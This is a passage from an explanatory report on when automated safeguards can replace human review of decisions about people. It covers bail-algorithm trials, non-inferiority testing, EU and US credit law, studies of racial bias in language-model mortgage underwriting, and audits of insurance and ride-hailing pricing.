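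*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results less favourable to algorithms. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to predict whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the predictions into a recommendation for release or cash bail. The researchers randomly chose which cases came to the judge with a PSA and analysed 1,891 first arrests. Judges agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. This does not prove that the PSA made no difference to accuracy, though the researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise.

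The researchers also compared the judge's decisions with those the PSA would have made alone, although it never decided a case in practice. Only cases where the two disagree can reveal a difference. The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the PSA, and the two disagreed in 284 of them. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, so the outcome of release is known. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail but the PSA would have released the person, so the outcome of release is unknown.

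The comparison can still be informative if one assumes the best case for the PSA. About a quarter of people in the whole sample later committed a new crime. If the same was true of the 195, the PSA would have imposed unnecessary bail on about 146 of them. Even if all 89 of the judge's stricter decisions were unnecessary, the PSA would have imposed 57 more than the judge. Using a more sophisticated method, the researchers also found significantly more unnecessary bail with the PSA alone. The result was clear for non-white and male arrestees but uncertain for white and female ones.

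Which method is better depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the evidence favoured the judge if imposing bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a new crime. At lower ratios, the evidence did not clearly favour either. They also gave Llama 3, a language model much weaker than those of late 2026, the information the PSA uses, and it too was harsher than the judge. These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

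The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. In Dane County, however, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the 943 cases, while the judge set it in 25%. Some of the PSA's extra errors may therefore come from a strict formula rather than poor predictions. A lender should check whether a different cut-off would change the result before concluding that either reviewers or software is better.

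Results from one place may not apply elsewhere, even with the same tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where the judges were harsher than the PSA. When they had not seen the PSA's recommendation, they set cash bail against it in 52.7% of cases and released people against it in 5.0%. Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning PSA scores into recommendations. A software vendor's trial at one bank is similarly weak evidence for another bank with different applicants and reviewers.

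### What drug and aviation regulators require

Companies that test drugs have to fix the margin before the trial and show that the trial could have detected a real difference. A regulator then examines the results, and passing the test does not guarantee approval. The US Food and Drug Administration published its final guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, in 2016, while the European Medicines Agency still lists its new guideline as a draft.

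These tests depend on earlier trials that measured how well the old treatment works, and on the assumption that it still works about as well. Hardly anyone has measured how many wrongful refusals human review prevents at an ordinary lender. But a lender can measure this without withholding review from anyone, whereas a drug company has to give some patients a placebo to learn what happens without treatment. The lender's software proposes an outcome before any reviewer sees the file, so the lender can reassess both the proposals and the final decisions and compare the results.

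The US Federal Aviation Administration can certify an aircraft that does not meet a safety requirement if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. The manufacturer has to identify the requirement and explain how its alternative serves the same purpose, usually with engineering analysis and tests rather than a randomised trial. This approach would suit functions of human review that are hard to measure, such as giving reasons. A lender would have to state what its reviewers did for applicants and how its automated safeguards do the same.

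In both fields, an outside body judges the evidence before the public depends on the product. Automated decisions about people usually have no such body, and nobody has set a standard measure or margin for them. OpenAI's exemption procedure comes close to prior approval.

### The evidence file

An operator that claims equivalent protection should put its evidence in one file that a regulator, a court or a model provider can check. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating internal approvals, sets three conditions for replacing a human review. The system must have the information it needs or be able to request it, its outputs must meet the review's quality requirements, and someone must have authorised it to act. The paper also notes that a system that refers every case to a person may avoid mistakes while doing almost none of the reviewing. The file should therefore include the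 hours people spend on referred cases.

| Part of the file | What it should contain | Example for the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The decisions covered, the measure, the baseline and the margin | Safeguards leave at most 0.5 points more wrongful refusals than 12-minute reviews |
| Tests | The plan, dated before the trial, all the results and a check on the re-adjudicators | A silent run on 7,500 files, then a randomised trial with 18,300 refusals per arm |
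| Group results | Rates and confidence intervals for each group, including inconclusive ones | No claim for groups too small to test at 0.5 points |
| Unmeasured functions | What reviewers did that the tests leave out, and who does it now | A named employee hears appeals and explains refusals |
| Monitoring | The size and frequency of samples, and the result that triggers an alarm | 1,000 re-adjudicated refusals per quarter, with an alarm at 42 wrongful ones |
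| Restoring review | The events that bring reviewers back, and the staff available to do it | Review resumes after an alarm or a major change to the model or data |

People seem to care about the unmeasured functions, which operators may be inclined to leave blank. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the error rate of a hiring process varied between 10% and 30%. If job seekers valued a right to appeal only because it corrects errors, it should have mattered more when errors were common. Its effect on their preferences changed by just 0.001 (90% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.022), well within the margin of 0.05 the researchers set in advance. The effect of human involvement fell by 0.046 as errors became more common, which also does not suggest that people value it only for correcting errors. An operator that reports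 only error rates therefore leaves out something applicants want.

The experiment also shows why the file needs a dated plan. Explanations and bias audits passed the same test at a margin of 0.05 but would have narrowly failed at 0.03. Without a dated plan, a reader cannot tell whether the operator chose its margin after seeing the results.

A quarterly sample can reliably detect a large decline in protection but not a small one. If 3% of refusals are wrongful, a sample of 1,000 refusals will contain 30 wrongful ones on average, and an alarm set at 42 will go off only about 2% of the time. If the rate doubles to 6%, the alarm is almost certain to go off that quarter. If it rises to 4%, the chance is only about 40%, so the lender should also add up results over several quarters. To act on an alarm, the lender must be able to restore human review quickly, which it cannot do if it has dismissed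 its reviewers. It could keep some trained staff on appeals and arrange for others to return at short notice.

### The ethics of randomising protection

A randomised trial deliberately gives some people less human attention than others. Doctors usually consider it acceptable to randomise patients only if they are unsure which treatment is better. If a lender's silent run shows that the safeguards miss many more errors than reviewers do, the lender is no longer unsure and should not start the trial.

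If the uncertainty is real, a trial may be fairer than what operators already do, which is to shorten reviews or replace software for everyone at once, without a comparison group. If the invented lender did this with safeguards one point worse than its reviewers, it would wrongly refuse 300 more people every year and might never find out. In the trial with a half-point margin, the same safeguards would wrongly refuse about 183 more. Re-adjudication would also find about 1,100 wrongful refusals across both arms, even if the safeguards were as good as the reviewers. The lender should offer all these applicants the loans they qualified for. Some of them would then be better off than without the trial, although the offer may come too late for someone who was buying a home.

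Consent is harder to obtain than in a drug trial, where people can refuse and still get the usual treatment. Someone who needs a loan may accept whatever process the lender uses, and a benefit claimant cannot go to another agency. The operator could let people opt out of the trial, though those who do may differ from those who stay. At a minimum, it should announce the trial, keep human appeals in both arms, and let an independent committee stop the trial early if the safeguards are clearly doing worse. It should begin with small loans or other decisions it can easily reverse. An agency could continue paying existing benefits until it has checked each proposed termination, so that the agency bears most of the cost of mistakes.

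Even with these precautions, people who think everyone is owed a human decision, whatever the error rates, will object to assigning that protection by lottery, even if nobody ends up with a worse outcome. The law or a model provider's terms may also rule out randomisation. For instance, a lender that uses Claude to judge loan applications cannot drop prior human review for half of them under Anthropic's policy. It can still run its safeguards silently, or keep a reviewer on every file and randomly add the safeguards to some of them. The second design would show whether the safeguards catch errors that reviewers miss, but not whether they could replace the reviewers.

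## Credit

European and American law give refused borrowers different rights, and each tends to leave in place mistakes that the other corrects. In the European Union, borrowers can ask the lender to have a person review the decision. In the United States, they are entitled to specific reasons for the refusal and can dispute errors in their credit reports, but no general federal rule obliges the lender to reconsider.

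### The European right to a person

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing" of personal data. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give his own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive gives an applicant with a yellow light in the German process the same rights as one with a red light, even though an analyst has already read his file. He also does not have to show that the lender relied strongly on a score, which was the test in the SCHUFA case.

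A lender that refuses an applicant must tell them that it used automated processing, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. This should help people who don't know they can object. However, a human reviews the decision only after the refusal and only if the applicant asks, and the article sets no deadline for the review and no qualifications for the reviewer.

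The same article requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about the applicant's finances, verify it where necessary, and not rely exclusively on credit history. They may not use social networks as a source. The information can include "other sources of repayment" and financial assets, so the man with the severance payment could argue that a form with a single field for income was inadequate. But a reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy, because the lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. The lender also cannot later cancel the loan on the grounds that it did the assessment badly, unless the borrower knowingly hid or falsified information.

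The directive covers loans of up to €100,000 and, for the first time, many "buy now, pay later" plans, according to Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU*. It excludes mortgages, so the German parents on leave would have to rely on the GDPR. Shops offer the instalment plans it does cover at the checkout for small sums, so the cost of a half-hour review may exceed the harm done by a refusal.

The rules have applied since 20 November 2026, but a directive does not by itself bind private companies, so each country has to write it into national law. On 1 October the European Commission gave 16 countries two months to finish doing so or risk being taken to court (Jornal Económico, *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr*, 2026). They include France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Ireland. Some may have adopted part of the directive, since the Commission's complaint was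 that they had not reported transposing all of it. Spain did not adopt its reform by the November date (Qué!, *Ley de crédito al consumo*, 2026). Austria has a new consumer credit act, which the retailers' association Handelsverband describes in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Italy published a decree in January, but its lenders have an adaptation period that may depend on further rules from the Bank of Italy. For now, a Spaniard who is refused credit by a private bank probably has to rely on the GDPR.

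### What the lender must explain

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on how much a company must reveal about an automated credit assessment (case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The company that ran the check invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the check worked.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. An applicant would learn almost nothing from a list of weights for the 2,409 features in the Spanish micro-loan records. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data. Such an explanation may not reveal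 errors in the data, such as the overstated debt in Aisha's case, so the lender should also show applicants the data it used.

Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the request. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's in each case. This makes the right stronger but slower to use, and someone who needs a loan this month cannot wait for a court to decide what he may see.

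### American adverse action notices

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US lender normally has 30 days to respond to a complete application. If it refuses credit or ends an existing account, which the law calls adverse action, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score and must identify what lowered the score.

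If a credit report contributed to the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to add to the notice the name of the bureau that supplied the report, the score the lender used, and the main factors that lowered the score. The lender must also tell applicants that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

This works best for someone like Catherine Taylor, whose record contained another person's history. She can find the false entry in her report and have the bureau remove it, which also protects her with every other lender that uses the bureau. It does less for the man with the severance payment. His credit report may be accurate, and a notice citing "insufficient income" would identify the problem, but the lender does not have to read his letter. Even when a bureau corrects a report, the applicant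 generally has to apply again, unless the lender chooses to reopen the case or a state law such as Colorado's provides for a review.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding their own model is no excuse. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if that reason did not describe what the model had done. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

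The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other guidance documents. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The bureau did not dispute the documents' content in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, advises lawyers on how to keep using the documents in court (NCLC, 2025). The withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit warning about AI, but lenders must still give specific reasons because that duty comes from the act and Regulation B.

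### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The bureau has changed discrimination law much more. Until 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", known to lawyers as disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that hit a protected group, such as Black applicants or women, harder than others without sufficient business justification. This matters for automated lending because a model can put such a group at a disadvantage without using race or sex and without anyone intending it.

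The CFPB removed the test in a final rule of 22 April 2026, which states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. The bureau had never taken this view of ECOA before, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. None of the three changes concerns adverse action notices.

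Courts may not agree with the bureau. Rouzer (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' side in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Lenders must also comply with other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants.

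Under a second final rule, dated 1 May 2026, lenders will not have to report their prices for small-business loans or their reasons for refusing them. Without those data, outside researchers who see that lenders refuse one group more often will find it harder to tell why.

### People and software as underwriters

The most direct comparison comes from car loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed a randomised experiment in which either software or human underwriters handled applications. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Its advantage was larger for complicated loans and where underwriters' own incentives could conflict with the lender's.

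In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied companies that used a credit platform to decide how much credit to extend to business customers. A random group got a slider to adjust the software's recommendation, and their credit portfolios then performed better than those of the other companies. A supplier may have heard that a customer has just lost a big order, which the model cannot know. The studies are therefore compatible, and they fit the evidence from child welfare and bail that people help mainly when they know more than the software.

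Neither study shows how many people a lender wrongly refused. Profit and defaults come from approved loans, and a lender can improve both by turning away more good applicants. Better results for the lender are a reason to use the software, but they do not show that it protects applicants as well as human review does.

Some evidence suggests that automation helps applicants too. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, examined emergency loans to American small businesses during the pandemic and found that banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their processing. The government guaranteed these loans, so lenders bore no credit risk, and the result may be better evidence about slow or biased handling of paperwork than about judging who will repay.

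*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. Models from three leading companies recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Instructing the models to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

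Instructions against bias look less dependable in newer work. When Agarwal and colleagues changed the applicant's neighbourhood instead of stating their race, the instructions did not consistently narrow the gaps. Both the models and the cue differed from those in the earlier work, so it is hard to know which explains the different result. A lender should therefore repeat its own attribute tests after every update.

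Bowen and colleagues also found that the models' recommendations correlated strongly with lenders' actual decisions. This does not prove the models are good, though a vendor might present it that way, because lenders' past decisions include the wrongful refusals that a safeguard is supposed to catch. A model that imitated lenders perfectly would repeat every wrongful refusal.

### When the policy is the problem

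Suppose the lender's policy is to count only wages and pensions as income. The man with the severance payment then fails to qualify, and the refusal is correct under the policy, so any complaint he has is about the policy itself. A reviewer who applied the policy faithfully would uphold the refusal, and re-adjudication would record no error.

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found that differences in credit scores, debt and other recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in refusal rates between white and minority applicants for American mortgages. About one to two percentage points remained, at least partly because of risk factors the researchers could not see directly. If that is right, checking individual files for biased decisions would remove only a small part of the gap. The rest depends on which criteria lenders use and where they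 set the cut-off.

A lender can ask whether the people its policy excludes would have defaulted, and whether another policy would serve its business as well while excluding fewer people from a disadvantaged group.

### Lending at random to learn who repays

Because of selective labels, the lender can answer the first question directly only by making some loans that it would otherwise refuse. If the invented lender picks 1% of its 30,000 refused applicants at random, it makes 300 loans. Say that 60 of them, or 20%, default. The 95% margin of error is

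1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. The default rate among all the refused applicants is then probably between 15.5% and 24.5%. With a gain of $1,000 on a good loan and a loss of $9,000 on a bad one, the lender breaks even at 10%, so it would lose money by approving them all. The experiment itself costs it $300,000, half of what it spends on reviewers in a year.

Even if refused applicants would default at an average rate of 20%, many of those just below the cut-off may be good risks. Suppose 5,000 of the refused applicants are near the cut-off and 12% of them would default, compared with 21.6% of the other 25,000. A simple random sample would include only about 50 loans from the first group, so the estimate of their default rate would be uncertain by 9 points. If the lender instead made 200 loans near the cut-off and 100 elsewhere, that uncertainty would halve to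 4.5 points and the expected loss would fall to about $156,000. To estimate the overall rate, the lender would then have to weight each loan by the number of applicants it represents, which is 25 near the cut-off and 250 elsewhere. The overall estimate would be less precise, at about ±6.8 points, but the lender most needs precision near the cut-off, where the results might lead it to change its lending rule.

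Approving proposed refusals at random is a poor way to find out whether reviewers choose better than software. Reviewers approve 2% of these applicants, so a random 300 would include about six whom they would have picked. Lending to people on whom the two disagree is more efficient. With 300 loans that only the reviewers would make, 300 that only the software would make, and default rates of about 10%, the difference between the two default rates has a margin of error of 4.8 percentage points. A trial of this size could show that one safeguard is much worse than the other, but would miss a slight difference.

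Borrowers also bear some of the risk, since a default damages their credit records, so the lender should keep the loans small and let people decline. In the EU, Article 18 forbids lending to someone whose assessment indicates that they are unlikely to repay. A European lender could therefore probably randomise only among applicants who pass that test but fall below its own, stricter cut-off.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

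In US law, a less discriminatory alternative is a model that reduces the gap in approval rates between groups while serving the lender's legitimate needs. Software is good at finding such models. Many models can predict defaults about equally well, and they do not all refuse the same people. A developer can train hundreds of versions by dropping or combining inputs, changing the settings, or adding a penalty for that gap. The developer then measures each version's accuracy and approval rates on loans it was not trained on, and discards any version that another beats on both accuracy and fairness.

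Suppose 10,000 of the invented lender's 100,000 applicants are Black and the rest are white. Its current model approves 52% of the Black applicants and 72% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.72. The search finds a model that approves 58% of the Black applicants and 71.5% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.81. With the new model, 600 more Black applicants and 450 fewer white applicants get loans. If the default rate rises from 4.0% to 4.1%, the lender's annual profit falls 1.5%, from $42.0 million to about $41.4 million.

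People disagree about whether the lender should accept this. If it tested the models on 10,000 past loans, each default rate would be uncertain by about 0.4 points, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. In 2024, the American lender Upstart and an independent monitor of its model failed to agree on how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still count as viable. Some people also object to choosing a model for its racial effects at all, since 450 white applicants lose loans the first model would have given them. The usual reply is that neither model uses race and nobody was entitled to the first one. Since the April rule, a lender that never searches for an alternative has less reason to fear the CFPB, although the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still give it a reason to search.

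*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that finds the linear model with the smallest gap that still meets fixed performance limits, or proves that none improves on the current one. This proof is valuable in a dispute because a lender could otherwise stop looking early, but it covers only linear models and the data at hand. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) shows that comparisons without fresh data can mislead, and concludes that legal judgments will have to consider whether a search was reasonable.

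Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally prevents US lenders from asking about race, so they have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. Better data may achieve more than a better model. *How Costly is Noise?* found that credit scores predict default less precisely for disadvantaged groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. It estimates that making the scores equally precise would cut the disparity in approval rates by about half. Lenders cannot achieve this by searching among models trained on the same limited files.

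### Which credit decisions need a person

The equivalence test gives different answers for different refusals, so the lender should not apply it only to the total. Suppose it sorts its 30,000 proposed refusals by how they came about:

- 12,000 fail a fixed rule, and 60 of these refusals are wrongful because of outdated records.
- 15,000 have complete data but a low score, and 540 are wrongful.
- 3,000 have missing or contradictory income, and 900 are wrongful.

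With 12 minutes per file, reviewers correct the 600 wrongful refusals in the first two groups and none in the third. The lender now leaves the fixed-rule refusals to software alone. It keeps the 12-minute reviews for low scores and gives reviewers an hour for each file with an income problem, including a call to the applicant. Total review hours stay the same. If reviewers correct 60% of the wrongful refusals in that last group, 420 people remain wrongly refused instead of 900, or 1.4% of the proposed refusals instead of 3%.

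The lender would pass the test easily overall, but the 60 people with outdated records would lose the review that used to help them. Their group's error rate would rise from zero to 0.5%, which is at the half-point margin, so the new arrangement would almost certainly fail a trial for that group. The lender could fix this by having the software fetch a fresh record before applying the rule. If this step catches 40 of the 60 errors, the rate falls to about 0.17%, and a large enough trial would probably show equivalent protection.

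The arrangements in the table seem reasonable on the present evidence. A lender must still keep prior review if its model provider requires it, and European lenders must offer human review on request.

| Credit decision | Suitable arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a small loan in full | Software, with limits on affordability and regular samples | The applicant gets what he asked for, so the main danger is a debt he cannot repay |
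| Refusing under a fixed rule | Software, a fresh check of the records, and a human appeal | Most errors are in records that software can check again |
| Refusing on a low score with complete data | Software with a human appeal, once a trial has shown equivalent protection | A reviewer with the same data has little to add to the forecast |
| Refusing someone with missing, unusual or contradictory income | A person who contacts the applicant before the refusal | The decisive fact is often outside the file |
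| Cutting an existing credit limit | Advance notice and quick correction by software, with a person for large cuts | The customer may already depend on the credit |
| Refusing a home loan | A person before the refusal | The loss is large, and an appeal may come too late to save the purchase |
| Choosing the model and the cut-off | A software search, with named managers who make the choice | An unfair policy does not look like an error in any one file |

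## Pricing

Pricing software rarely refuses anyone. A driver who asks for car insurance gets a quote, and if it is high, she may not know that the insurer would have charged someone else less. Because she wasn't refused, she has no obvious decision to appeal.

There are also too many prices for people to check. Suppose a car insurer gives 200,000 quotes a day. Checking each one for two minutes would take about 6,670 hours, a full day's work for roughly 890 reviewers. At the invented lender's cost per minute, this would cost about $670,000 a day.

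The reviewers would not find much either, because they cannot tell whether a single quote of $1,060 is too high without knowing what similar drivers pay. Many unfair differences come from the pricing formula and affect thousands of quotes at once, so examining the formula makes more sense.

### When a price is an adverse decision

A price increase can be an adverse decision about an individual, but whether it is depends on what similar customers pay. Suppose a driver's premium rises from $1,000 to $1,400. If every customer pays 40% more because repair costs have gone up, the insurer hasn't singled her out, though she may have to sell the car. If other drivers with the same expected claims still pay $1,000, the insurer is treating her worse than them, even if she can easily afford the increase.

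EU privacy regulators look mainly at whether the person can still get the product. Their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR say that personalised pricing could have a significant effect if prohibitively high prices effectively bar someone from goods or services. An extra $400 would not usually do that. But the guidelines also say that a decision with little effect on most people can seriously affect a vulnerable person, such as a low-paid driver who needs the car for work. The insurer's software has no data on what she can afford, so the insurer cannot easily tell in advance which quotes meet this test. Colorado's new law on automated decisions has a similar threshold, while California's rules generally do not cover prices.

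The US Supreme Court chose a different comparison in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007). It held that a first insurance quote can be adverse if the company would have charged less without considering the applicant's credit report. This comparison is easier to apply because the insurer can calculate the price with and without the report.

A workable test could treat a price as adverse if it makes an important product unaffordable for the customer, or if it is more than a set tolerance above what the operator charges other customers who cost the same to serve. The operator can check the second condition without knowing anything about the customer's finances.

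### Prices based on risk and on willingness to pay

An insurer that prices by risk starts with expected claims. A driver with a 5% chance of a $12,000 claim has an expected cost of $600, and one with a 10% chance has an expected cost of $1,200. The insurer then adds expenses and profit to set the premium. The premium can be wrong because a fact about the driver is wrong or because the formula is inaccurate for similar drivers.

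Loan rates work similarly. Suppose a lender needs to get back an average of $1,050 for every $1,000 it lends for a year, and recovers $400 when a borrower defaults. It must charge 6.3% to people with a 2% chance of default and 8.4% to people with a 5% chance. A higher rate also makes the loan harder to repay, so a borrower whom the lender wrongly considers risky may become riskier.

A company can also base a price on how much the customer is willing to pay. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that the New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company. The whistleblower said the company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. Smalley adds that public evidence of such pricing is limited.

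Better data can improve a risk-based price, but they do not protect someone from a price based on her willingness to pay. If a company correctly guesses that she is desperate, a reviewer has no error to correct. The only effective protection is to limit which data the company uses or how far its prices can vary.

Companies can mix the two methods. For example, an insurer might raise premiums at renewal for customers who rarely shop around, even though their risk has not changed. The insurer should therefore record its estimate of each customer's cost separately from the final price. Otherwise an auditor will struggle to tell how much of an increase reflects risk.

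### What price audits have found

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports on an audit of Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, that the advocacy group carried out with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers simultaneously added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their online baskets and took screenshots of the prices. The audit covered five shops and had 437 participants, and the researchers analysed 193 complete submissions.

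The platform offered 74% of the items at more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest differences reached 23%. The total price of a basket varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that Instacart's price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is the difference between always getting the highest prices and always getting the lowest. If Instacart varied prices at random, most families' gains and losses would largely cancel out over a year.

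The researchers found only small price differences by shoppers' age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and these could be due to chance. The audit therefore shows that shoppers paid different prices, but not that Instacart tailored those prices to each person. With 193 shoppers, it could not rule out modest differences between groups. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the programme in December 2025.

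Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* reported a larger spread among Uber and Lyft fares that 174 volunteers in 18 US states checked in March and April 2026. The median difference between a route's lowest and highest price groups was about 50%. All 30 routes had at least two price groups, and the largest difference was 163%, according to the Miami Herald's *Uber, Lyft accused of charging different fees for the same rides*.

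Both companies objected that the rides were not really the same, because fares respond to demand in real time. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Same rides, different prices* reports Lyft's claim that even two minutes can make a big difference. Consumer Reports (2026) compared requests made within a few minutes of each other, many within the same minute, so the objection is stronger for some comparisons than for others. An auditor could settle it by including pairs of identical accounts that request the same ride at the same moment. If their fares differ as much as other people's do, personal data probably explain little of the variation in fares.

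### Two drivers with the same expected cost

An insurer can test its own system more cleanly by changing one fact in an otherwise identical application. For example, it could invent two drivers who differ only in where they were born. Both have the same car, address, mileage and claims record, and the insurer expects each to cost it $800 a year. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car insurance, builds on a 2021 study in which birthplace and gender influenced quotes.

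Before running the test, the insurer sets a tolerance of 2%, or $20 on a $1,000 premium. The driver born locally gets a quote of $1,000 and the one born abroad gets $1,060. The gap is three times the tolerance, but it may occur only with this combination of car and address, so the insurer repeats the comparison with 400 pairs that represent its range of customers.

Suppose the drivers born abroad pay $12 more on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of $60. The standard error is 60 / √400, or $3, so the 90% confidence interval for the average gap is

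12 ± 1.645 × 3, or about $7 to $17.

The whole interval is within the tolerance of −$20 to $20, so the insurer passes even though the gap is clearly greater than zero. Unlike the non-inferiority test for safeguards, this equivalence test limits the gap in both directions, because the insurer should not overcharge either group.

An average can be acceptable even when some pairs differ widely. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 28 of the 400 pairs differ by more than $100. The insurer should set a second limit for individual pairs, for example that no more than four may differ by more than $100. With about 28 such pairs, the insurer would fail that test and have to find out which combinations of facts cause the large gaps.

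Software can produce the 800 quotes in minutes, which is much less work than deciding thousands of refused loans again. But the method depends on the claim that both drivers cost the insurer $800. Because of selective labels, an insurer whose high prices have driven away most customers born abroad has little evidence of what such customers cost.

The formula could also pass by using the driver's address as a substitute for birthplace, which is called proxy discrimination. An auditor can detect this only by comparing what different groups pay at the same level of risk. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) made this comparison using published quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every insurer charged $34 to $158 a year more in largely minority areas than in white areas of comparable risk.

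The researchers present this as an illustration of their method because they had data on postal areas, not individual drivers. In a separate test for proxy discrimination, the standard statistical formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With a corrected formula, the effect was statistically significant for all 34 and exceeded the chosen threshold for 16. An insurer that can choose the formula after seeing the results may therefore be able to choose whether it passes, so a regulator should specify the method as well as the tolerance.

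### Controlling the pricing formula

In much of the United States, insurers have to file their rates with a state regulator and then charge those rates, so an actuary can examine one formula instead of 200,000 quotes. The regulator can also set a ceiling. ResourcePro's *Amended Reg 4-2-85* explains that premiums for Colorado's standardised health plans must not exceed a set maximum.

Another option is to limit how much premiums can differ between customers. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have expected claims of $800 and the other half $1,600. If the highest premium may be only 1.5 times the lowest, the insurer can cover its claims by charging $960 and $1,440. High-risk customers then pay $160 less and low-risk customers $160 more. A cap keeps insurance affordable for more people, but somebody has to decide whether that justifies the extra cost to low-risk customers, who may leave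 for an insurer without a cap.

Regulators can also ban certain inputs. For example, EU insurers may not charge men and women different premiums based on sex, but many other facts about a customer are related to sex. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the EU's insurance authority, repeats two examples from the European Commission. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it may not base premiums on the driver's height or weight. To use a proxy for sex, an insurer has to show that the proxy serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Software can detect that a proxy is related to sex, but people have to judge whether the insurer has a good enough reason to use it.

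EIOPA's opinion explains how national supervisors should apply existing law to AI that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk. It therefore covers car and home insurance but not the pricing of life and health insurance. EIOPA assigns human oversight within the insurer to the board, which is responsible for the overall use of AI, to compliance staff and auditors, who check that it is lawful, and to actuaries, who oversee the models in their area. EIOPA does not ask anyone to review individual quotes. Customers should be able to get a simple explanation of how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them, and to seek redress through the insurer's ordinary complaints procedure.

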